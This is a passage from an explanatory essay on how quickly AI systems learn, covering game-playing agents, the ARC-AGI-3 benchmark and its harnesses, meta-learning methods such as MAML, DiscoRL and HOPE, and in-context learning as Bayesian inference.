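Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of all the games. Double DQN, a reinforcement learning program that starts with almost no prior knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In *Bait*, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 actions. Double DQN took 250,000 actions to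 finish two levels and had not finished a third level after a million.

EMPA had two large advantages, however. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to make sense of a picture. It also expressed its theories in part of the language the games were written in, so the right theory was very likely to be among those it considered, like the correct rule among the four in the earlier example. The comparison with Double DQN is also lopsided, as Tsividis and colleagues point out, because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when programs like Double DQN are still moving at random. The experiment is good evidence that the right priors are enough for learning at human speed, but it doesn't show how a program could get them without a programmer who already knows what kind of game is coming.

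### Practising inside a learned model

A program can also learn a world model of the game from scratch and use it in place of some of the real play.

The agent first plays a little and stores each situation, the action it took, and the situation and reward that followed. A network learns to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and the action. It learns something about how the game works from every stored action, even one that earned no points.

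Next, the agent practises in imagination, without playing the real game. It starts from a stored situation and uses the network to predict the result of one action, then of another after that, and so on. It can try many such sequences and learn to prefer actions that lead to high predicted rewards.

The agent can also reanalyse old play once its network has improved. It returns to stored situations, searches again for the best action in each, and trains on the new answers. This lets it learn from a single real action many times. It then goes back to the real game, where it reaches new situations and discovers which of its predictions were wrong.

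*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes an agent of this kind. One of its tests was Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 old Atari games. Each action lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so this is about 6,700 seconds, or a little under two hours of play. The usual score for each game is

(agent's points − points from random play) / (human tester's points − points from random play)

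so 0 means random play and 1 means the level of the human tester. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. A few games with enormous scores can pull up the mean, so the median is the better guide, and it implies that the agent beat the tester on at least half of the games. The agent also started without any knowledge of objects or gravity. Two hours is a long time by the standards of Dubey's players, but it is far below the tens or hundreds of hours that Tsividis and colleagues give for ordinary reinforcement learning.

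EfficientZero V2 fails on some games in which points are rare. This is to be expected, because imagined play can lead only to rewards that the network has learned to predict, and the network can't predict a reward that the agent has never come across. EMPA avoided this problem by deliberately seeking out informative contacts, but it relied on built-in assumptions to identify them.

Minecraft, which has an open, randomly generated world, has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because finding a diamond requires a long series of tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced a version of an agent called Dreamer that found diamonds without learning from any human play. Every copy succeeded within 100 million steps, or almost 1,400 hours at the game's rate of 20 steps a second.

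Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from recorded play and practised inside that model, without playing the actual game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain any diamonds purely from recordings. It did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitating recordings, and used 100 times less data. Dreamer 4 also beat versions of itself that only imitated the recordings. Even for imitation, starting from the network trained to predict the game worked better than starting from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, so learning to predict had apparently given the network a useful prior for acting.

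Imagined practice is still practice, though. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest in imagination, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. People can rehearse in their heads too, but they take in little else while doing so, and nobody can imagine millions of games in an afternoon.

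I think the saving is still real, because a robot that practises within its own model of the world wears out fewer parts and breaks fewer objects.

Comparisons with people, however, should include the imagined play in the total. It makes up for scarce real play, just as entrants in the Slowrun made up for scarce text with hundreds of passes over it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Atari games are decades old, and developers have had years to tune their programs to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test learning in games that neither people nor programs have seen before. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls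 do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical player can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

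The score depends on the number of actions. For each level,

level score = (h/a)²

where h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a is the number the AI system took. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. A system that needs 100 actions where the human figure is 10 scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

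Take a game with five levels and a human figure of 10 actions on each. A system completes the first level in 10 actions and the next two in 20 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

It has completed three of the five levels, but its score is much lower than the 60% a simple count would give. A system can score somewhat more than 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but its score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

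### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at the March release was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human figure then came from the second-best of ten players. The April version of the technical report uses the easier human figure given above, and its top score is 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

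| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested the model at only one of its reasoning settings. Both September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

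A harness is the program that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the game, passes on the model's moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still access. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

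OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 40 grids at most, since each grid has 4,096 cells. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

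Astra's results show the same effect on private games. It scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. Oddly, on the Standard harness it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

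Because the model was the same, the 37-point difference between Astra's two best scores mostly reflects how much of its reasoning each harness carries over to the next move, not how quickly it can work out a rule. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning between key presses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

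The Provider Adapter also differs from a harness built for particular games, because its features are general ones for managing long conversations. In an early test on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a specially engineered harness and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, people no longer use actions more efficiently than AI systems, at least in small games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize had expected people to keep that advantage. Astra was more expensive, however. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

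Even when Astra takes few actions in a new game, it draws on everything it learned in training. ARC Prize can keep its games private but can't stop a developer from training on imitations. According to the technical report, something like this may well have happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their code for colours in its reasoning without being told it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out.

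Smaller systems remain far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a later score of 16.53 in the foundation's public competition, where entrants have nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. An earlier prize-winning entry scored 1.21. Several other systems reportedly score close to 100% on the public games, but those results mean little because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

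### Whether the puzzles favour human eyes

ARC-AGI-3 relies only on priors that its designers consider basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. These are close to the priors that Dubey and colleagues found so valuable. A person sees the grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives a long string of colour codes in which a cell and the one below it are 64 places apart. A low score might therefore reflect trouble perceiving the grid more than slow learning.

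*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) takes this view of the two earlier benchmarks, in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Its method solves some very hard puzzles but fails some that people find simple. In one puzzle, the examples could plausibly mean that a red box turns blue only when a line runs through it, or whenever a line touches it. Choosing the intended rule depends on sharing the designer's sense of what is natural. Most of the puzzles are less ambiguous.

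For ARC-AGI-3, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the grid as raw numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and in six when it could also write code and had a description of the layout. A person needed about ten. These large differences come from a single trial of each form on an introductory level.

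Poor visual perception can't explain all of the low scores, though. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol received every grid as text in both harnesses, and its score still almost tripled when it could remember its reasoning. The visual objection therefore applies most strongly to treating the March 2026 scores as a measure of learning ability alone. It does little to weaken Astra's result, because priors that favour people make it harder for a machine to beat them. Astra may well have absorbed many of the same priors from human text and pictures. Redrawing the private games as Dubey and colleagues redrew theirs would show how much Astra's speed depends on those priors.

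## MAML and DiscoRL: learned starting weights and learned update rules

Programmers wrote EMPA's assumptions about games by hand, while Astra learned its own from whatever was in its training data. Meta-learning instead searches directly for a useful prior.

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The learner repeatedly moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

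new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

People normally choose a model's starting weights, usually at random, and write the rule for each update, including the loss. An outer loop can learn either one instead. MAML learns the starting weights, DiscoRL learns the update rule, and a recent architecture called HOPE learns some of both.

### How MAML finds a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary gradient descent, on a few examples, would be enough to learn a new task. As before, let ω stand for the starting weights and θᵢ for the weights after learning task i. Each round of MAML has four steps:

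1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
2. For each task, compute the loss on a few examples and take a gradient step from the shared start. This is the inner loop: θᵢ = ω − α∇Lᵢ(ω)
3. Measure the loss of θᵢ on other examples from the same task.
4. Move the start so as to lower the total of those losses. This is the outer loop: ω ← ω − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

Lᵢ is the loss on task i, ∇ is the gradient with respect to ω, and α and β are the two step sizes. The inner loop can take several steps instead of one.

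Only the loss after the inner step counts, so starting weights can do badly on every task before that step and still be good if a single step corrects them.

### One weight and two tasks

A network with a single weight, x, shows how much this matters. Task A's loss is x², which is lowest at x = 0, and task B's loss is 0.1(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. The inner step size is 0.4. For simplicity, both loops use the same loss.

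Joint training looks for one weight that suits both tasks without further learning, by minimising the sum of the two losses. Task A's loss is ten times task B's at the same distance from its best value, so the minimum is at x = 1/11, or about 0.09.

MAML takes the inner step before adding up the losses. The gradient of task A is 2x, so the step moves x to x − 0.4 × 2x = 0.2x, which removes 80% of the distance to the best value. The gradient of task B is 0.2(x − 1), and the same step removes only 8% of the distance. After the step, the losses are

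task A: (0.2x)² = 0.04x²

task B: 0.1 × 0.92² × (x − 1)² ≈ 0.085(x − 1)²

Their sum is lowest at x = 0.085/(0.04 + 0.085), or about 0.68. MAML starts nearer to task B because the learner reaches the answer for task A quickly from almost anywhere but adapts to task B slowly.

| Method | Starting x | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.070 |
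| MAML | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.027 |

MAML's starting point is about five times worse before any learning but 2.6 times better after one step. With two inner steps, the best starting point would move to 0.98, almost all the way to task B.

The outer loop must also compute how far the end point moves when the start moves. In this example, moving the start by one unit moves the end point by 0.2 in task A and by 0.92 in task B. In a large network, finding these factors requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues therefore tried a first-order version that omits the second derivatives, in effect treating both factors as 1. In the example, that version would settle at 0.32 and leave a total loss of 0.044, so it would get only part of the benefit. On their image tests, however, it did about as well as full MAML and ran roughly a third faster. They suggest that their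 networks were almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

### The original results

In one early test, Finn and colleagues gave a network five to 20 points from a sine wave of unknown height and offset. A MAML network could complete the curve even when all the points came from one half of it. A network given ordinary training on many such waves could not, because the waves have different values at the same input, and the best single answer is an average that fits hardly any of them.

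MAML became popular because of its results in few-shot image classification. In MiniImagenet, the learner trains on 64 classes of pictures and is tested on 24 others. In each test task, it gets one or five labelled pictures from each of five new classes and must sort more pictures into those classes, so guessing would score 20%.

| Method in 2017 | One picture per class | Five pictures per class |
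|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| Matching networks | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Meta-learner LSTM | 43.4% | 60.6% |
| MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |

On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, MAML scored 95.8% when choosing among 20 new characters after seeing one example of each. The best earlier method had scored 95.0%.

MAML also worked for reinforcement learning, where most rival image-classification methods could not be used. A simulated four-legged robot had to run either forwards or backwards, with only its reward to indicate which. It adapted after one gradient step, based on 40 trial runs of up to 200 actions each. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks sometimes gave a worse starting point than random weights.

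These scores are now of mainly historical interest, but researchers still disagree about why MAML worked.

### Fast learning or good features

A network's early layers turn a picture into features, such as the presence of fur or a straight edge, and its final layer, called the head, turns those features into an answer. MAML could succeed because the early layers adapt quickly to each new task, or because the outer loop has already found features that suit nearly all the tasks, so that only the head needs to learn. Either way, the head has to change, because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in the next.

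Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by training a network with MAML and then freezing its early layers while it adapted to a new task. Accuracy on MiniImagenet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The early layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

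They then removed the inner loop for the early layers during training as well, and called the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". The outer loop still trained the whole network, but the inner loop changed only the head. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImagenet, and it beat MAML on Omniglot. It also earned more than twice as much reward as MAML when a simulated cheetah had to work out which way to run. Each training step was 1.7 times as fast as MAML's. After training, Raghu and colleagues could discard the head and classify a new picture by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples, without changing any weights.

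In these tests, nearly all of MAML's advantage came from features the outer loop had already learned. Adapting the early layers added at most about two percentage points. The two-task example correctly describes what MAML optimises, but the solutions MAML found on these benchmarks relied less on the inner step than that example suggests.

Whether the outer loop finds better features than ordinary training depends heavily on how the ordinary training is done. Raghu and colleagues thought the outer loop was particularly good at finding features, because one kind of ordinary training on many tasks at once gave features that were worse than random ones. But Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a network on the training classes in a conventional way, froze it, and fitted a simple linear classifier to its features for each new task. This outperformed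 the best few-shot methods of the time, including sophisticated meta-learners. The result also suggests that the weak fine-tuning score from 2017 reflected a problem with that baseline more than a limit of pretraining.

Both studies concern new classes that resemble the old ones. Features learned from photographs of animals may be of little use for medical scans, in which case the early layers would have to change. BOIL, a later method, does the opposite of ANIL and changes the early layers in its inner loop but not the head. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test pictures came from a different dataset. Learning to adapt quickly may therefore be most valuable under distribution shift, which the standard benchmarks barely tested.

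In practice, large pretrained models now do most of what MAML was meant to do. A developer trains one network on a huge and varied dataset, then fits a small classifier to its features, fine-tunes some of its weights, or puts a few examples in its input and leaves the weights unchanged. Pretraining takes far more compute than MAML's outer loop, but it doesn't need a carefully arranged set of small tasks, and one model can serve millions of users. Some newer systems still use two loops, such as SEAL, in which the outer loop trains a language model to write its own training material.

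### How DiscoRL learns an update rule

Good starting weights help only if the new task can use what they contain, but a better update rule could help even with a task nothing like the earlier ones.

Reinforcement learning is an obvious place to look for a learned update rule, because its existing rules are complicated and people found them largely by trial and error. Many of these rules train an agent to predict how much reward it will get from a given situation, then make an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues asked whether a program could discover alternatives to concepts as basic as predicting reward. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts to learn a whole rule with little built-in structure had not yet succeeded. It described a narrower approach, which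 was to learn one component of a known family of rules and then use the result to write a new rule as an ordinary formula.

*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, returned to the more ambitious aim of learning the update rule itself. It uses two kinds of network. Each agent has a network that chooses its actions and also produces extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate meta-network receives the agent's predictions and rewards. Its output defines a loss, and the agent learns by changing its own weights to reduce that loss. The meta-network replaces the formula that a researcher would otherwise write.

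The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its advice is useless. It improves in a cycle:

1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment.
2. All the agents update their weights using the same meta-network.
3. The training program estimates how well the updated agents perform.
4. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes that change.

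As in MAML, the outer loop accounts for how a change affects the learning that follows. Here ω denotes the meta-network's weights, and θᵢ denotes the weights of the agent in environment i. After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents.

Oh and colleagues also found that the extra predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent would soon be about which action to take.

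### Results on Atari and elsewhere

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. According to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier rule designed by people. This score is an average over the middle half of the results, on the same scale as EfficientZero V2's scores.

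Disco57's agents played for far longer than two hours, so this score does not show that Disco57 is more sample-efficient than EfficientZero V2, whose median was 1.29. The score also comes from the 57 games used to find the rule. Each agent began from scratch, but the meta-network had already been adjusted to suit those games.

The better evidence comes from environments that weren't used to discover the rule being tested. Oh and colleagues tried Disco57 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, a survival game, NetHack, a dungeon game, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They report that the rules performed well even where the agent's observations and possible actions were very different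 from those in training. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods.

DiscoRL's performance rose with the number and variety of training environments, as expected if the meta-network is learning something general about how to learn. Language models similarly improve with more varied text. DiscoRL makes long training more productive, but a new agent trained with it still needs a great deal of play and can't learn a new game in a few dozen actions.

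### When discovery pays for itself

DeepMind used roughly a thousand cores of its specialised AI processors for two to three days to find Disco57, and about twice as many cores for Disco103. Discovering Disco57 took around 600 million steps in each Atari game, or about 34 billion in total. These steps are part of the prior of every agent that uses the rule, much as the extra pictures were part of the prior in Thrun's shoe experiment.

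The computing cost is repaid after

number of training runs = cost of discovery / (cost of one run × share saved)

Take a discovery cost of 65,000 core-hours, which is about what a thousand cores use in 65 hours. If an ordinary training run costs 100 core-hours and the new rule halves that, each run saves 50, so it takes 1,300 runs to break even. A laboratory that trains agents on all 57 Atari games from three random starts makes 171 runs in one experiment, and would break even during its eighth. If each run costs 10,000 core-hours, 13 runs are enough. (The run costs and the saving of one half are assumptions chosen for illustration.)

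The calculation is very sensitive to the share saved, which could be zero or negative in an environment unlike those used for discovery. Encouragingly, the rules also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training data than the agents Oh and colleagues used to find them. A laboratory could then discover a rule cheaply on small agents and save money on large ones. The case is stronger still for robots if a rule discovered in simulation reduces the number of real movements they need, because those movements are slow and expensive.

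DeepMind has publicly released the weights of Disco103, so most users don't need to repeat the computation that discovered it. The remaining question is whether it works better than a well-tuned conventional rule on their own problem. Other ways of searching for rules take less compute, but there is little evidence about which is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a severe lack of earlier comparisons between methods.

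### HOPE and learning at several speeds

MAML and DiscoRL both keep the outer loop separate from the learner that people eventually use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a whole model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each learning from its own data at its own speed.

Behrouz and colleagues apply this view first to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, responds to every new token but keeps nothing after the text is gone. The other main component, the feed-forward layers, holds knowledge from training and stops changing when training ends. They compare this to a kind of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

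HOPE, their proposed architecture, fills in the speeds between these extremes. It has a chain of feed-forward blocks that go on learning while the model reads. Each block waits for a fixed number of tokens, C, and then makes one update:

new weights = old weights − step size × sum of the gradients from the last C tokens

Over a text of 8,192 tokens, a block with C = 512 updates 16 times and one with C = 2,048 updates four times. The faster block adapts closely to the current text but may overwrite what it learned earlier. The slower block may still hold the lost information, and the faster one can partly recover it.

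In front of this chain is a smaller memory with a more elaborate learning rule. In simplified form, the rule is

new memory = share kept × old memory − step size × gradient of the memory's error

The error is the difference between what the memory returns for an input and what it should return. The full rule also erases some of what the memory already holds for similar inputs. In an ordinary network, a person sets the step size and how much of the memory to keep. In HOPE, small networks produce new values for both as the model reads, along with the target that the memory should return. The same rule updates these small networks. Their starting weights come from an outer loop, as in MAML, so HOPE learns both starting weights and parts of its update rule.

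### The evidence for HOPE

Behrouz and colleagues trained several architectures with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, HOPE had a perplexity of 14.4, compared with 17.9 for a Transformer and 15.6 for Titans, an earlier Google design that HOPE extends. HOPE averaged 58.0% accuracy on common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 53.4% for the Transformer and 56.8% for Titans.

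Some of these figures are directly relevant to sample efficiency. A smaller HOPE model, with 760 million parameters and only 30 billion tokens of training, reached a perplexity of 18.7, close to that of the larger Transformer, which had trained on more than three times as much text. But much of this improvement comes from Titans, whose own smaller version reached 20.1.

Despite these gains, HOPE did much worse than the Transformer at finding the right item among several similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, scoring 14.8% against 61.4%. Attention keeps every earlier token available, while HOPE must compress the text into a memory of fixed size. A hybrid with attention and the chain of feed-forward blocks scored 60.8%, so the blocks themselves did not cause the drop.

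HOPE is mainly meant to keep learning without catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites old. In one test, models had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in their input. An ordinary model that relied on in-context learning lost most of what it had gained. Versions with more memory speeds lost less, and the version with three additional speeds almost matched the ordinary model's results when the languages were learned separately. In another test, Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models to use the new blocks and taught them new categories of text in stages. The converted models did better than ordinary ones given the same 15 billion tokens of additional training.

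Behrouz and colleagues removed or changed components one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the chain of feed-forward blocks raised perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0 and lowered reasoning accuracy by 0.8 points. They conclude that every component helps, but fixing the part that forms the memory's queries slightly improved perplexity while reducing accuracy.

Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes HOPE as having "infinite, looped learning levels", but the translation test used at most three additional levels. The paper states more cautiously that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, because a network of limited size must forget some things to make room for others.

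There is little independent evidence on HOPE. Google has released neither code nor trained weights, according to *HOPE*, an unofficial version on Hugging Face. That version has 30.6 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as the largest HOPE model that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch, and takes around seven hours to train on one graphics processor. It can show that the published equations are enough to build a model that runs, but it is too small to confirm the comparisons with Transformers. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying memory to images, adds a control on the size of its updates, and proves that this control keeps the memory stable. Its experiments concern vision, so the language results still rest on Google's own tests. Those tests used models trained on at most 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what recent open models use.

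## In-context learning: adapting without changing weights

HOPE changes some of its weights as it reads. A network can also learn with every weight frozen, because its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input, can store information about what it has seen so far. Similarly, a program can learn how often a coin lands heads without changing itself, by keeping one count of the heads and another of all the flips. Its estimate improves as it counts more flips. During in-context learning, the weights correspond to the program and the activations to the counts.

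### A hidden state that learns

In November 2016, two groups trained networks of this kind for reinforcement learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, which takes its input one step at a time and passes a set of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current situation, its last action and the reward that followed. It keeps its hidden state while it plays several episodes of one task. Then the training program resets it and draws a new task.

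The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. Using the total encourages exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the network is never told to explore, but that exploring early raises its reward in later episodes.

Duan and colleagues tested the network on slot machines that each give a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They compared it with the Gittins index, a rule that is optimal for an endless version of the game in which later rewards count for less.

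| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² kept up in the shorter games but fell behind in the longest. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

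Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network on a game with 11 levers and five pulls. One lever pays 5 and nine pay 1. The last pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which lever pays 5. Pulling this informative lever first earns an average of 0.55, then 5 from each of the other four pulls, for a total of 20.55, while searching the other ten levers averages 11. With its weights frozen, the trained network pulled the informative lever once and then the lever that paid 5.

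They also adapted an experiment from 1949, in which the psychologist Harry Harlow repeatedly offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which ever hid food. In their version, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures and had to learn which one earned a reward. From the second trial on, a successful network always chose correctly, even with pictures that had not appeared in training. But only 43% of the training runs with the best architecture produced such a network.

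What the network learned in training could also hurt its performance. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1 used that fact well, but did worse than other networks when the two levers' chances were independent.

### The surprise of GPT-3

Like MAML, both of these systems needed researchers to arrange a set of tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, only to predict the next token of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes tests of the model with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as fitted in its input, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On three-digit addition, GPT-3 got 34% right with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with many. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy.

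A likely explanation is that ordinary text contains many small tasks. One document may list French words with translations, and another may be a table of football results. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it uses the beginning to infer what kind of document it is. Each document then serves as a task for the inner loop, and training on billions of documents serves as the outer loop, although nobody designed it that way.

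### Predicting a coin of unknown bias

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, described this kind of learning as Bayesian inference, in which the training tasks supply the prior. Coins show how it works. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks by repeating four steps:

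1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Flip it 100 times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to each actual flip.

A coin with bias θ lands heads three times in a row with probability θ³, which averages 1/4 over all the coins. The probability of four heads in a row averages 1/5. So of all the training sequences that begin with three heads, (1/5)/(1/4) = 80% continue with a fourth.

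If the network predicts heads with probability p at this point, its average loss is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. Predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and predicting 0.99 gives 0.93. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.8. The same argument for k heads in n flips gives

probability of heads = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This formula gives the prediction with the lowest loss for this collection of coins, so the network can learn it through training without anyone programming it in. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a network to reach such an optimum: some setting of its weights must represent the optimal predictor, and training must find that setting.

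The network is then calibrated on coins like those it trained on, since its 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. On ordinary coins, which are nearly fair, the same prediction after three heads comes true only about half the time. The network calculates correctly but starts from a prior that doesn't fit ordinary coins, and three flips are too few to reveal the mistake.

More flips can correct it. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 51/102, or 0.5. But more flips don't help if heads and tails strictly alternate. A person would soon notice the pattern, while a predictor that follows the formula would keep predicting about 0.5, because its prior includes only coins whose flips are independent of one another.

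### Errors that more training can't remove

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the average squared error of in-context predictions into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction from the same examples. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains even for the best predictor.

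After three heads, the best estimate of the coin's bias is 0.8, and the variance of the bias around that estimate is 0.027. A network that estimates 0.9 has a Bayes gap of 0.1² = 0.01, so its expected squared error is 0.037. Better training can remove only the 0.01, and reducing the rest takes more flips. Averaged over all the coins, the posterior variance after n flips is 1/(6(n + 2)), which falls from 0.033 after three flips to 0.0016 after 100.

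The split holds for any model, but Wakayama and Suzuki's stronger results require the new task to come from the same mixture as the training tasks, and the mixture to contain a finite number of task types. The examples must also be independent of one another once the task is fixed, and carry enough information to tell the types apart. Under these conditions, the error from not knowing the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples. In an experiment that mixed linear and non-linear functions, about three examples were often enough to identify the type. The remaining error came from not knowing which function of that type had produced the examples.

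They also prove an upper limit on the Bayes gap, but only for a simplified Transformer that gives every example equal attention. The limit shrinks as the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task grow. They found the same pattern in a standard Transformer. A formula using both numbers explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas using only one explained 3% or less. If the inputs shift after training, the gap can grow by at most an amount proportional to the shift.

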